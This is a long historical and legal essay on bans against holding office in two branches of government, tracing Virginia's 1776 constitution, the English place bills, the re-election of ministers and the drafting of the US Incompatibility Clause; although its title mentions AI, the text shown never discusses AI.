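# Bans on holding office in two branches of government, and what an equivalent rule for AI would be

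## What an incompatibility rule is

An incompatibility rule forbids one person to hold two named public offices at the same time. Anyone who ends up with both can comply by giving one up. Typical rules keep members of a legislature out of posts in the executive (the ministers and departments that carry out the law) or keep judges out of political office. Lawyers usually treat these rules as part of the separation of powers, the doctrine that no one person or group should make the laws, carry them out and judge cases under them, though a constitution can include or omit them independently of the doctrine's other parts.

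Virginia's constitution of 1776, as transcribed in the Library of Virginia's *First Virginia Constitution, June 29, 1776*, required the legislative, executive and judiciary departments to be "separate and distinct, so that neither exercise the Powers properly belonging to the other". The same sentence then forbade any person to "exercise the powers of more than one of them at the same time", except that justices of the county courts could sit in the Assembly.

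Those are two demands. The words about departments concern institutions, so an Assembly that decides a lawsuit breaks them even if none of its members has ever been a judge. The words about persons concern the offices a person holds, so a judge who takes a seat in the Assembly breaks them even if the courts never legislate and the Assembly never decides a case. Seventeen days earlier, the Virginians had made only the first demand. The 12 June text, in The Founders' Constitution's *Virginia Declaration of Rights, sec. 5*, separates the legislative and executive powers from the judicial but does not forbid one man from holding two offices. Its safeguard is rotation, which required legislators and executive officers to return to private life at fixed periods so that they would feel the burdens they had laid on everyone else.

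### Functions, persons and checks

M. J. C. Vile's *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* (1998) gives the standard analysis of the doctrine's parts. Vile tried to avoid the word "power" because writers had used it in at least five senses, including a legal authority, a branch of government and the people who staff the branch. Three elements of what he called the "pure doctrine" matter here: government is divided into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, each agency keeps to its own function, and no one belongs to more than one agency at a time. Vile meant this version as a benchmark, and thought that few people had ever held it and that governments had rarely practised it.

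Separation of functions means assigning lawmaking, execution and judging to different institutions. It covers both what Vile calls agencies and what he calls functions, since separate tasks need separate bodies to do them. Separation of persons means requiring different people to staff those institutions. Vile regarded support for this requirement as the mark of a true separation-of-powers theorist, because distinct agencies with distinct functions could still have the same members.

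An incompatibility rule is the usual legal tool for separating persons, and the separation can be partial. Vile allowed for some people to belong to two branches, as long as the branches did not overlap completely. It then matters how many people may belong to both, which ones, and with what authority. According to Vile, the answers people gave to these questions in the mid-nineteenth century became the basis of parliamentary government.

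Checks and balances, by contrast, are powers that let one institution block or correct another, such as a veto over legislation or the impeachment of an official. The pure doctrine of the separation of powers excludes them, because a president who vetoes a bill is taking part in lawmaking. It relies only on dividing work among several bodies to check power, an approach Vile called "negative," and it offers no remedy when one of them oversteps. To fill that gap, constitution-makers borrowed the veto and similar powers from older theories of mixed government.

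The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, drew the lines a little differently. He distinguished three principles that people tend to run together:

- dividing power, so that no one person, group or agency has too much of it;
- checking power, so that one body ordinarily needs the concurrence of another;
- separating power, so that lawmaking, judging and administration stay distinct from each other.

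Waldron distinguishes the three principles by what each would permit. Someone who wants only to divide power can accept any dispersal, and may want a finer one than three branches provide, such as a legislature with two chambers. Someone who wants only checks can give the veto to a court or to an agency that is half court and half regulator, without preferring either. For someone who wants separation, the classification of the powers is essential. Waldron even faulted Vile for adding to his definition that each branch would check the others, which Waldron thought let the other principles back in.

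An incompatibility rule does not fit neatly on Waldron's list. It directly limits what one person can accumulate, so it is most obviously a way of dividing power. It does not sort tasks or give anyone a veto, and whether it also protects the integrity of judging or lawmaking needs further argument. The separation of powers can be described without it. Cass Sunstein's *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* breaks the American version into six prohibitions, such as the ban on the legislature exercising judicial power, and all six are about institutions. A person could hold a seat in two branches without violating any of them, as long as each branch did only its own work.

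### Four combinations

Since functions and persons can each be separate or not, there are four possible arrangements.

| | Different people | The same people allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Functions separate** | The US Congress and the federal departments: one legislates, the others execute, and nobody may belong to both | British judges who heard cases in court and also took part in legislation in the House of Lords |
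| **Functions not separate** | Virginia soon after 1776: judges could not sit in the Assembly, but the Assembly decided legal disputes itself | The dictator whom some Virginian legislators wanted in 1776 and 1781, a single man with every power |

Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that the framers of Virginia's 1776 constitution had meant to keep the departments apart, but that "no barrier was provided between these several powers". Judges and executive officers depended on the Assembly for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, so they were unlikely to resist if it took over their work. Resistance would have been useless anyway, because the Assembly could pass its decision as a statute that bound them. By Jefferson's account, it had already decided many disputes over rights that belonged in court, and was increasingly in the habit of directing the executive during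 its sessions. He warned that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". He did not accuse the members of bad intentions, but he thought that good intentions would not last.

The historian Edward Corwin thought this problem was general among the early state constitutions. In his view, which Waldron repeats, their separation of powers "was verbal merely" and in practice meant little more than a ban on holding more than one office. If he was right, that ban was the main part of the doctrine to take effect, and it did little to keep the branches' functions separate.

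Aileen Kavanagh, in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*, describes the reverse arrangement. Defenders of the British judges in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, argued that they brought legal expertise to legislation and remained independent when they decided cases. The two roles were kept apart mainly by unwritten conventions of self-restraint. The example is imperfect because the country's highest court was for a long time a committee of the House of Lords, but a lower-court judge with a seat there fits well enough. A Virginian county justice in the Assembly also fits, at least on paper.

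Jefferson reports that in December 1776 members of the House of Delegates proposed creating a dictator with legislative, executive and judicial power over life and property. He says the same proposal fell only a few votes short in June 1781.

The table does not show a middle case, in which one person holds several functions but performs them separately. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. Waldron describes how such a judge would solemnly give himself the directions he would otherwise have given jurors, then make findings of fact, and turn to the sentence only after a guilty verdict. Waldron calls this separation "in thought". He sees value in it because it is far from simply lashing out at the defendant. But he doubts that it is enough without separate institutions and personnel, because a ruler who holds every power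 will find it hard not to start blurring them again.

### One job offer under four rules

Several other rules deal with conflicts between offices and are easy to mistake for incompatibility rules. Suppose a prime minister offers the post of finance minister to a legislator two years into a four-year term.

Under an incompatibility rule, a legislator who is offered a ministry may accept it if she gives up her seat, and she can stand for election again once she has left the ministry. An ineligibility rule bars a person from an office for a period, even if they resign the office they hold. If the period is the term she was elected for and two years of it remain, she must wait two years before she can become a minister. A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass between leaving one office and taking another. If it is one year, she could resign now and join the government next year. Recusal,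 which is much less demanding, means withdrawing from a single case because of a conflict of interest. She would keep both positions but stay out of, for example, a parliamentary inquiry into her own ministry's accounts.

Under an incompatibility rule, a prime minister can still tempt a legislator with a better job, provided the legislator is willing to give up her seat. An ineligibility rule removes that temptation for as long as the period of ineligibility lasts.

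Virginia used both kinds of rule in 1776. According to the text in the Library of Virginia, the two houses chose an eight-member Council of State to assist the governor, and could choose councillors from among their own members. A delegate who became a councillor could not sit in either house while he held the office, which is a simple incompatibility rule. Every three years, the houses had to remove two councillors, who could not return to the Council for the next three years. A governor could serve at most three years in succession and then had to wait four years before serving again. The last two rules are ineligibility rules, although they barred a man from his own former office rather than a different one.

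### The five parts of a rule

An incompatibility rule has to specify five things: who is subject to it, which offices they may not hold, what event triggers it, what happens after a breach, and who enforces it. Drafters often leave some of these unsettled, which causes problems.

The people covered by an incompatibility rule need not match a branch of government. Under Virginia's constitution, the Assembly could not include judges of the higher courts, the state's secretary, its attorney-general or anyone else who held a "lucrative" office, though county justices were exempt. The constitution also barred ministers of the Gospel of every denomination, even though their ministry was not a state office.

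The forbidden offices are easiest to identify if the drafter names them, as in the bar on councillors sitting "in either House of Assembly". Virginia's general clause refers instead to the powers of each department, so anyone applying it must first work out whose powers a given post carries. That can be hard because, as Kavanagh points out, courts make rules of procedure, legislatures resolve disputes over contempt, and executives write a great deal of delegated legislation. The present clause, in Ballotpedia's *Article III, Virginia Constitution*, keeps both demands of 1776 but adds a proviso that lets the General Assembly create administrative agencies with whatever authority it prescribes. Without the proviso, a strict reading of the clause would threaten such agencies, because they commonly make rules and also decide cases under them.

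A rule that names offices avoids much of this. *One Person, One Office* (Calabresi and Larsen, 1994) compares the American ban on members of Congress holding federal office with the rule that each state elects two senators, and regards rules as simple as the Senate one as in effect self-enforcing. The comparison is a little generous, since it is easier to count senators than to agree on what an "office" is.

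The ban may take effect when a person is appointed to the second office, is elected to it or starts exercising it. For Virginia's councillors, it took effect when they sat in the Assembly. For judges it applied earlier, because they were "incapable of being elected". Jefferson had wanted an early trigger for every office. Teaching American History's *Draft Constitution for Virginia*, his 1776 proposal, says that nobody exercising one kind of office is "capable of appointment to the others". A legislator who wanted a judgeship would have had to resign before he could be appointed, with no guarantee that he would be. Under the general clause that Virginia adopted, he could secure the appointment first and resign on the day he began work. The later trigger reduces the candidate's risk and makes movement between branches much easier.

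Someone who breaks an incompatibility rule may lose the old seat or the new post, or his official acts may be void. A legislator who loses the old seat in effect resigns it by accepting the new job. If the law cancels the new appointment instead, the legislature keeps its member and the government has to find someone else. Voiding the acts is harsher and less well targeted, because much of the harm falls on people other than the offender. People who won their cases before a judge with no right to sit may have to start again, and people who lost have a reason to look into the judge's other jobs. Virginia's constitution made councillors incapable of sitting in the Assembly but did not settle whether a delegate who joined the Council vacated his seat or only stayed away from it.

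It also did not name an enforcer for either rule. The obvious candidates are the legislature, the courts and whoever makes the appointment. But a legislative majority may not want to unseat one of its own, a court usually has to wait for someone to bring a case, and the appointing authority is often a party to the breach. Sometimes people follow the rule even though nobody enforces it. Calabresi and Larsen find that unwritten American traditions discourage plural office-holding well beyond what the constitutional text forbids, though they do not claim that a court would enforce these traditions. Most Americans assume that a person may not hold two such offices, so it seldom happens.

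## English attempts to keep royal office-holders out of the House of Commons

In the 1690s, members of the English House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament, tried repeatedly to shut out placemen, members who also held paid posts from the Crown. Historians call a bill for this purpose a place bill. Parliament enacted a total ban in 1701 but repealed it before it took effect. The rule that replaced it allowed a member who became a minister to stay in the Commons if his constituents re-elected him. Part of that rule survived until 1926.

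### How patronage worked

After William III and Mary II replaced James II in the revolution of 1688, Parliament met every year and the Crown relied on the Commons for money to fight France. Ministers needed reliable majorities and, according to Cannon's *place Acts*, soon turned to patronage, the use of appointments, pay or pensions to win political support.

Calabresi and Larsen explain that the monarch could still create offices and titles and hand them out without asking Parliament, at a time when office was one of the main routes to money and social standing. He could win over an influential member by making him a minister. Other members might support the government in the hope of a post, a pension or a title. The prospect of a post could secure more support than the appointment itself, because a single vacancy could keep several members loyal until someone filled it.

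Members who already had a post could lose it. Sir Francis Winnington, a critic of the court in the debates of the 1690s, had been Charles II's solicitor-general until around the end of 1678. According to *Place Bills and the Separation of Powers* (1965), he lost the job because he had failed to oppose an attack on the king's chief minister, the Earl of Danby.

Governments also paid some members directly. In January 1693, a Mr Pelham told the Commons that a colleague who had sat in Charles II's "Pensioner Parliament" had, on orders, paid pensions to thirty of its members. This story, from British History Online's *Debates in 1693*, is hearsay. The Commons soon examined a more recent case, against Lord Falkland, a member who was also the first commissioner of the Admiralty. According to British History Online's *Second parliament of King William*, in March 1693 Falkland told a navy official,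 on the king's written order, to supply £4,000 in notes payable to various names "or Bearer" and to tell nobody. He took his letter back from the official once investigators began asking questions. Falkland swore that he had given half the money to someone who sat in neither House and still had the rest. The investigators could not discover who had cashed the notes. The Commons voted by 175 to 137 against sending him to the Tower and reprimanded him instead. A ban on holding office would not have stopped payments like these, if members were receiving them.

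Critics in the Commons also complained about how the Crown filled its offices. In January 1694, according to British History Online's *Debates in 1694*, a Mr Hutchinson claimed that ministers appointed members for their skill in managing the House rather than in their offices, "which they either mind not, or know little of". Winnington, more politely, said he thought well of many of the office-holders but believed they would not have had their offices if they had not been members.

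### How placemen voted

Showing that members received offices is much easier than showing that the offices changed their votes. After the dissolution of 1780, opponents of the government circulated a broadsheet listing how members had voted in recent divisions. *Economical Reform and 'The Influence of the Crown', 1780* (1956) says the sheet noted the offices, or the ties to office-holders, of those who had voted with the government. Because the notes covered only those members, a reader could count how many government voters had something to gain, but not how many office-holders had voted against the government. The sheet therefore could not show how reliably office-holders supported it.

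For earlier periods, *Place Bills and the Separation of Powers* considers counting the office-holders who spoke or acted as tellers against the Crown, but rejects the method as obviously fallible. It is also often hard to tell which measures in the earlier parliaments were the Crown's.

Some placemen were unreliable supporters of the government. The Spectator (1957) describes two Tories, Sir John Philips and Sir John Hinde Cotton, who took office in the 1740s. Philips seemed determined to be as troublesome in office as he had been in opposition, and resigned after a few months. Cotton opposed the government more often than he supported it, and the government dismissed him a year later. Both men were recruited from the opposition, so they may not have been typical placemen, but Cotton's dismissal suggests that ministers expected support in return for a post.

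A placeman might have voted for the government even without his place. The historian Lewis Namier's *Country Gentlemen in Parliament 1750-1783* describes independent members who had no post and followed no party leader, but thought it their duty to support the king's government for as long as they honestly could. Governments also had good reason to give posts to people who already agreed with them. The best evidence that places changed votes would be members who switched sides soon after gaining or losing office, and Philips and Cotton are poor examples of that.

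Still, patronage did not need to change many votes to affect the result. The groups historians can count were small for a House of 513 members, or 558 after the union with Scotland in 1707. There were thirty pensioners under Charles II, if Pelham's informant was right, and about fifteen government contractors in both 1778 and 1781. But votes in the Commons were often close. In the winter of 1693, it rejected a bill for more frequent elections by 146 votes to 136, and refused by 185 to 175 to find the admirals guilty of a breach of trust. Six members switching sides would have changed either result.

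### The place bills of the 1690s

The idea of a ban predated William's reign. In 1645, during the Civil War, Parliament's Self-Denying Ordinance required members to give up their military commands and most civil offices. An earlier draft was stricter. According to *Place Bills and the Separation of Powers*, the final version arguably allowed a member to resign a post and then accept it again.

By 1692, William's Parliament had nicknames such as the "Officers' Parliament". The Victorian historian Macaulay, in *The History of England from the Accession of James the Second*, describes two popular remedies: a place bill, which Tory reformers generally preferred, and a law limiting each Parliament to three years. A time limit would give the court less opportunity to win members over. A Mr Hopkins told the Commons, "They come up hither free-men, but are here made bond-men."

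Sir Edward Hussey's place bill passed the Commons in the winter of 1692–93 without a division. Macaulay explains that it barred anyone elected after 1 February 1693 from accepting any place. The Lords rejected it by 47 votes to 45, counting proxies. The main objection was that it might prolong the existing Parliament. Sitting members could still accept places, so the court would have more influence over this Parliament than over any later one, and therefore a good reason not to dissolve it.

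The peers who had supported the bill recorded their dissent. They trusted that the king would never take advice so destructive to his subjects' right to elect new Parliaments. They also argued that the Commons would hardly have passed a measure against its own members' interests unless the need was plain. This argument is weak, since the bill would not have affected those members until they stood for election again.

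The Commons tried again the next session, with a bill "touching free and impartial Proceedings in Parliament". According to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*, the House read it on 14 November 1693 and passed it on 4 December. Under the terms Macaulay gives, a member elected after 1 January 1694 who accepted a place of profit would forfeit his seat and could not sit again in the same Parliament. This was an ineligibility rule, because giving up the place would not have let him return.

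The Lords then added an exception: "unless he be afterwards again chosen to serve in the same Parliament." After that, the bill no longer forbade anyone to hold both positions. A member who took a post only had to win re-election to keep both the post and his seat.

Macaulay thought the amendment removed nine tenths of the bill's effect, both good and bad. He believed that the heads of the great departments should sit in the Commons and that minor officials should not. The original bill would have excluded both groups, while the amended one admitted both, so storekeepers and commissioners of wine licences could sit alongside the Chancellor of the Exchequer. He also mocked the Commons for being perfectly willing to accept the change. That is unfair, because the House first rejected the Lords' amendments, on 21 December, and appointed a committee to argue the point with them before it eventually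 gave way.

William vetoed the bill even in this weaker form. The Commons debated the veto on 26 January 1694 and resolved, with only two or three members dissenting, that whoever had advised it was an enemy to the king and queen and to the kingdom. (The printed report of the debate carries a heading about a bill for frequent Parliaments, but the resolution itself names the place bill.) Robert Harley pointed out that the king could veto bills but the Commons could veto money. Charles Montagu defended William, asking why a king who had a veto should not use it on this bill as on any other. The House sent William a protest that earlier monarchs had rarely refused such bills. He replied that he had great regard for Parliament's advice, but he made no concessions.

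### The ban of 1701

In 1700, Princess Anne's last surviving child died, and Parliament had to decide who would succeed William and Anne. The *Act of Settlement, 1701* gave the succession to Sophia, Electress of Hanover, and her Protestant heirs. It also placed limits on these future monarchs. One of these limits barred anyone with "an office or place of profit under the King", or a pension from the Crown, from serving in the House of Commons.

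The office clause covered secretaries of state and customs clerks alike, and even a small pension was enough to disqualify. The Act did not specify whether a member who accepted a post would lose his seat or the appointment would be invalid, and it named nobody to enforce the ban. A neighbouring clause prevented foreigners from receiving Crown lands through trustees, but the office clause had no such provision, so a member might have arranged for a friend to hold a post on his behalf.

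The office clause also did not say when it would take effect. The clauses on the Privy Council, foreigners and judges each stated that they would apply only once the new line of succession began. The office clause relied on the opening of its section, which introduced "further provision" for the period after William and Anne had died without heirs. William died in 1702 and Anne in 1714, so the ban would have first applied thirteen years after the Act passed, under George I, Sophia's son.

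If the clause had come into force, no minister could have sat in the Commons, the chamber that controlled taxation. Cannon thinks it would have divorced the executive from the legislature "on the American pattern", but that slightly overstates its effect. The ban covered only the Commons, so a king could still have chosen ministers from the House of Lords, who would have taken part in legislation there.

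### The compromise of 1705–07

Parliament used the Regency Act of 1705 to repeal and replace the office clause, nine years before the clause would have taken effect. It re-enacted the replacement in 1707 to cover the new Parliament of Great Britain, created by the union with Scotland.

The new rule barred from the Commons anyone who held an office created after 25 October 1705, the day the current Parliament first met. It also barred the holders of certain named posts, such as colonial governors and commissioners of wine licences, and anyone whose pension the Crown could stop at will. A member who accepted an older office lost his seat, but he could stand in the resulting by-election and, if he won, hold both the seat and the office. Army and navy officers could accept a new commission without facing a by-election.

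A member of the Commons who accepted the post of secretary of state from the Crown had to give up his seat, but he could return as a minister if he won it again. A member who accepted a place on a board set up in 1710 could not sit in the House for as long as he kept that place, even if his constituents wanted him back. An army captain with a seat in the Commons could become a major and go on sitting.

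Only the ban on holders of new offices was a true incompatibility rule. It stopped the Crown from filling the House with placemen by creating new posts. The by-election let voters decide whether to accept an office-holder as their representative, but a minister who sat for a borough that the government controlled had little reason to fear it. Namier counted thirty-two seats in such boroughs, although he later decided that one of the boroughs, Hedon, did not belong on the list.

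### The narrower bans

Bans on particular groups of officials were more successful than general bans. Parliament excluded various tax officials from the Commons while the general bills were failing, and it added more groups in 1742 and 1782.

| Year | Whom the Act kept out | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1694 | Various tax officials | 5 & 6 William & Mary c. 7 |
| 1700 | Excise officials | 11 William III c. 2 |
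| 1701 | Customs officials | 12 & 13 William III c. 10 |
| 1705, re-enacted 1707 | Holders of new offices, some named officials, and people with pensions at the Crown's pleasure | 4 Anne c. 8; 6 Anne c. 41 |
| 1742 | Navy and victualling commissioners, and most departmental clerks | 15 George II c. 22 |
| 1782 | Government contractors | 22 George III c. 45 |

Books give different dates and chapter numbers for some of these laws. *Place Bills and the Separation of Powers* dates the first to 1694–95, but the citation it gives is for the session that ended in April 1694, the session in which William vetoed the general bill. The article also cites the customs Act under the eleventh and twelfth years of William's reign, but a law of 1701 should be cited under the twelfth and thirteenth, as the Act of Settlement is. Chapter numbers for Anne's reign vary because two editions of the statutes number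 the chapters differently. The Regency Act is chapter 8 in one and 20 in the other, and the Act of 1707 is chapter 7 or 41. Some writers also date these two Acts to 1706 and 1708, because each session of Parliament ran into the following year.

The customs ban of 1701 took effect within months, at the end of the Parliament that passed it, while the Act of Settlement's clause was not due to take effect until a new dynasty took the throne. *Place Bills and the Separation of Powers* finds it unclear whether the Acts of 1705 and 1707 were also meant to change the bans on tax officials.

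The Act of 1742 followed the fall of Robert Walpole, who had led the government for two decades with the help of patronage. It drew a line close to the one Macaulay later wanted, barring departmental clerks from the Commons but exempting more political posts, such as the secretaries to the Treasury and the under-secretaries of state.

By 1780, the opposition was attacking the Crown's influence with several bills. Clerke's bill would remove government contractors from the Commons. Crewe's bill would take the vote away from revenue officers, whose jobs depended on the government. Edmund Burke's bill would abolish many offices and limit royal pensions, leaving the Crown with less to give. The reformers presented the programme as a way to save money, but they were open about their main purpose. John Dunning told the Commons, "The reduction of the influence of the Crown is the first." Clerke's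 bill became law in 1782.

Contractors held no office, but a profitable contract could give a member the same reason to please the government. About fifteen contractors sat in the House, so excluding them had little immediate effect. Cannon judges that the place Acts as a whole made little difference, because the growth of the civil service, army and navy gave governments more new patronage than the Acts took away.

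### Why Parliament gave up the total ban

Calabresi and Larsen report two explanations for the retreat of 1705. The first is that the ban was impractical. The historian Goldwin Smith thought Parliament could not have enforced it, and Margaret Banks thought the inconvenience would have outweighed the benefits. Under the ban, no minister could have asked the Commons for taxes or defended the government's policies in its debates. The second explanation is from the legal historian William Holdsworth, who suggested that Parliament passed the ban while its independence was still new, and reconsidered cutting its links with the Crown once it felt secure.

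The practical explanation has the better evidence. The Lords had proposed re-election as early as 1693, when the Commons was investigating secret payments and William was vetoing its bills. Parliament could hardly have felt secure then, so the idea of letting ministers back in did not depend on confidence. The ban was also repealed after only four years, which is a short time for a legislature to stop fearing the Crown, particularly during a war and with a foreign dynasty about to inherit the throne.

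The Act of 1705 also shows that some of the fear remained, since a Parliament that felt entirely safe would not have needed to exclude the holders of every future office. It was still there 75 years later, when Thomas Townshend told the Commons that the influence of the Crown had "enormously increased".

But the need for ministers explains only part of the compromise. To keep ministers in the Commons, Parliament could have listed the dozen or so great offices and banned the holders of all others. Instead it let in the holders of almost every old office, however minor, and did not exclude most of the clerks until 1742. Holdsworth may therefore be partly right. Members seem to have become willing to accept the placemen they already had, as long as the Crown could not create posts for more.

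The members' own ambitions probably mattered too, though nobody in these debates admitted it. The bills of 1692 and 1693 applied only to people elected after a future date, and the ban of 1701 would begin under a future dynasty, so the members who voted for them could still take office in the meantime. The delay also made the ban of 1701 easy to repeal, because nobody had yet lost a seat or a salary under it.

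### The end of ministerial re-election

The re-election rule spread beyond Britain. South Carolina's constitution of 1776 contained a version of it, which the state dropped in 1790. *The Case of the Missing Premier* (Isaacs 2017) traces the rule through parliaments on the British model, where it affected how governments were formed and caused some premiers and ministers to lose their positions. Western Australia was the last place to use it.

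In Britain, the by-elections gradually became party contests that voters could use to punish the government. By the early twentieth century, few people still suspected a new minister of having sold himself to the king, but his opponents could use the by-election to try to defeat him at an awkward moment. In 1912, Sir Arthur Haworth became a junior lord of the Treasury and had to defend his seat in South Manchester. The Henson Journals record that he lost by 579 votes on a swing of 24 per cent.

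Parliament ended the practice in two stages, so some accounts date its end to 1919 and others to 1926. The Re-election of Ministers Act 1919 exempted members who took office within nine months of a general election, and an amending Act of 1926 removed the requirement altogether.

Dr G. C. Clayton, who moved the second bill, argued that a prime minister should be able to choose the best man for a post without considering the size of that man's majority at the last election. *Ministers and Elections*, in Papers Past, reports that his seconder, Major Hugh O'Neill, observed that nearly all the members who had insisted on keeping the nine-month limit in 1919 had since become ministers themselves.

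Members of the Commons still use the old rule to give up their seats. In 1624 the House resolved that members could not resign, but accepting a Crown office vacated a seat, so a member who wanted to leave could ask for an office with no duties. Members now do this by becoming steward of the Chiltern Hundreds or of the Manor of Northstead, two posts that current law lists as disqualifying for this purpose.

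## How the American Incompatibility Clause was drafted and how it applies

The Incompatibility Clause, in Article I, section 6 of the Constitution of 1787, provides that "no Person holding any Office under the United States ..." It is much like the ban that the English Parliament passed in 1701 and repealed before it took effect.

The clause is clear about whom it covers, the members of the two houses, but not about the other four things such a rule has to specify. Members may not hold "any Office under the United States", a phrase the Constitution never defines. The ban begins once an office-holder is a "Member", but the clause leaves open when a newly elected person becomes one. It also doesn't specify whether an offender loses the seat or the office, or who enforces the ban, although another clause makes each house the judge of its own members' elections and qualifications.

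The drafters could have copied a fuller rule from the Massachusetts constitution of 1780. It listed posts that legislators could not hold and treated accepting one as resigning from the legislature, according to *The Incompatibility Clause*, an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

The clause also does not prohibit several combinations of offices. A federal judge may hold an executive post, and a member of Congress may hold state office. Charles Carroll sat in both the US Senate and the Maryland Senate from 1789 to 1792, and gave up the federal seat only because Maryland had banned the combination. Calabresi and Larsen count 47 state constitutions that now bar state officers from federal office. The clause does not even prevent one person from sitting in the House and the Senate at the same time, though as far as Calabresi and Larsen can tell, no one ever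 considered that possibility.

### Governors' patronage and the first state constitutions

The colonists had much the same complaint as the English reformers but less protection. Neither the Act of Settlement nor the Regency Act restrained the royal governors in America, who could give posts to members of the colonial assemblies. Calabresi and Larsen explain that offices were especially attractive in the colonies because there was no hereditary nobility and an appointment was often the main route to social standing. One critic accused the governors of filling the courts with "bankrupts, bullies, and blockheads". Much of this invective dates from the war with Britain, and it is not evidence of how many votes the governors gained.

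After independence, most states took the power to appoint high officers away from the executive and gave it to the legislature. None let a governor create offices at will. As an additional precaution, every state constitution of the period except New York's and South Carolina's had a strict rule against serving as a legislator and an executive officer at the same time. New York excluded only the state treasurer from its legislature. New Jersey's declared purpose was to keep its legislature free "from all suspicion of corruption". Several states also excluded military officers and government contractors, and they excluded contractors some years before Clerke's Act did so in Britain.

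Moving appointments to the legislature created a different danger, since members could now give the posts to one another. This had already happened on a small scale before independence in Massachusetts, where the lower house commonly chose one of its members as its clerk. Samuel Adams held both positions for several years and was paid for each. The state's 1780 constitution ended the practice.

The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States before the Constitution, addressed the same problem by barring a delegate to Congress from any national office for which "he, or another for his benefit" received pay. Congress appointed the national government's civil officers, so without this rule a delegate could have voted himself a salary. The phrase "another for his benefit" covered a delegate who held an office but had a friend collect the salary for him. Delegates could still hold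 unpaid offices. The clause of 1787 does not mention pay, so it bars members of Congress from both paid and unpaid offices.

Calabresi and Larsen conclude that the Incompatibility Clause began as an ethics rule and had little to do with the separation of powers. The Articles of Confederation support them, because Congress was the only permanent branch under the Articles and there were no branches to keep apart. The clause's position also supports them, since it directly follows the provisions on congressional pay and is in the same sentence as another rule against profiting from office. They also argue that the wording shows suspicion of office-holders, because it bars them from being members of Congress. This is weaker evidence, because the rule would have the same effect if it barred members from holding office.

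### The Convention of 1787

The delegates in Philadelphia hardly disagreed about incompatibility, but they argued over a much stricter ineligibility rule, which would have barred members of Congress from office even if they gave up their seats. Each state had one vote in the Convention, and a state whose delegates split evenly counted as divided.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
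| 22 June | Delete the ineligibility rule (Gorham) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 23 June | Limit it to offices created or better paid during a member's service (Madison) | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 23 June | Keep the full rule for a member's term | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 June | Extend it for a year after the term | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 14 August | Take up a simple incompatibility rule instead (Pinckney) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 September | The same proposal again (Pinckney) | 2 | 8 | 0 |
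| 3 September | Limit the ineligibility to newly created offices (King) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 September | Limit it to offices created or better paid during the term (Williamson) | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The draft before the Convention in June made members of the lower house ineligible for state and national offices while they served and for a year afterwards. George Mason of Virginia wanted to keep this rule. In James Madison's notes, printed in Teaching American History's *Friday, June 22*, Mason dwells on corruption in the British Parliament and calls the disqualification "a corner-stone in the fabric". Calabresi and Larsen quote another version of this remark as praise for the Incompatibility Clause, but Mason was defending the broader rule, most of which the Convention later abandoned.

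His opponents feared that the rule would keep able people out of Congress or out of office. Rufus King of Massachusetts thought it would discourage merit and give the executive an excuse for bad appointments. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked what would happen in a war if the best commander was a member of Congress, alluding to the last war, when the commander-in-chief was chosen from Congress. Alexander Hamilton cited David Hume's view that the Crown's influence over Parliament, which people called corruption, was essential to the British constitution's balance.

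Madison offered a compromise the next day. He thought the worst abuses were unnecessary new offices and higher salaries, so he would bar members only from offices that Congress had created or made better paid while they served. According to Teaching American History's *CC Day 26*, he agreed with Mason that the Virginia legislature had been shamefully partial to its own members. But he said it was equally notorious that the state's best citizens were reluctant to serve in it and left the seats to "unfit characters". Recruiting for a national legislature would be harder still, he argued, because members from distant states would give up more to attend. He also argued that a ban would not end favouritism, because outsiders would gather near the seat of government and court the members. Mason replied that ambitious people would enter the legislature anyway, to display their talents and prepare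 for later advancement.

Most of the other objections concerned evasion. Roger Sherman of Connecticut said that Congress could create a new embassy, the executive could move an existing ambassador into it, and a favoured member could then take the ambassador's old post. King thought that even a complete ban would fail, because a member could use the same intrigues to get a job for his son or brother. Elbridge Gerry answered that members would go further for themselves than for their relatives. That is a fair reply, since a rule can reduce corruption without eliminating it. Mason considered the extra year essential to stop members from arranging an office for themselves and taking it when their term ended. Hamilton replied that a friend could hold the post for the year and then step down.

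The delegates had little direct evidence on whether a strict rule would drive away good candidates. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina claimed in August that no state had made its legislators ineligible for office, and his opponents did not produce a counterexample that day. In June, Daniel of St Thomas Jenifer had said that Maryland's senators served for five years and could hold no other office, and that this had won them the people's confidence. His account is some evidence that voters liked such a rule, but it does not show whether the rule drove away good candidates.

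By August the draft barred members of both houses from holding federal office for the whole of their elected term, and senators for another year. Pinckney proposed instead that a member who accepted a paid office would simply vacate his seat. Teaching American History's *CC Day 60* records his argument that ineligibility degraded people the voters had trusted, and his hope that the Senate would become "a nursery of statesmen". Mason responded by sarcastically proposing to delete the whole section, so as to better encourage "exotic corruption" in American soil.

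Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought that postponing the reward would deter few ambitious men, who would happily serve two or seven years to qualify for something better. Wilson objected that at the end of his term, such a man would have to either run again, which would disqualify him again, or tell his constituents that he had served them only to get an office. John Mercer of Maryland went further than either and defended patronage itself. He said that an executive with no force at its disposal needed influence over the legislature, and would otherwise be a "mere phantom of authority".

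Only the military argument swayed the rule's firmest supporters. Edmund Randolph of Virginia said that no other argument had made any impression on him, but he accepted that a country at war might need to appoint a commander from Congress. The next draft limited the ineligibility rule to civil offices and added a separate incompatibility rule for all offices.

The Convention settled the matter on 3 September, when Pinckney's proposal lost by eight states to two, according to Madison's *Monday, September 3*. New Hampshire, Maryland and Virginia had supported it in August but now opposed it, and Madison gives no reason. King then moved to limit the ineligibility to offices created during a member's term. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania argued that a strict rule would increase the executive's influence. A president who could not appoint a member would appoint the member's relations, and the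 grateful member would stay in Congress and vote with him. If he appointed the member himself, he would lose that vote. This argument depends on an incompatibility rule, because without one the president could appoint the member and keep the vote.

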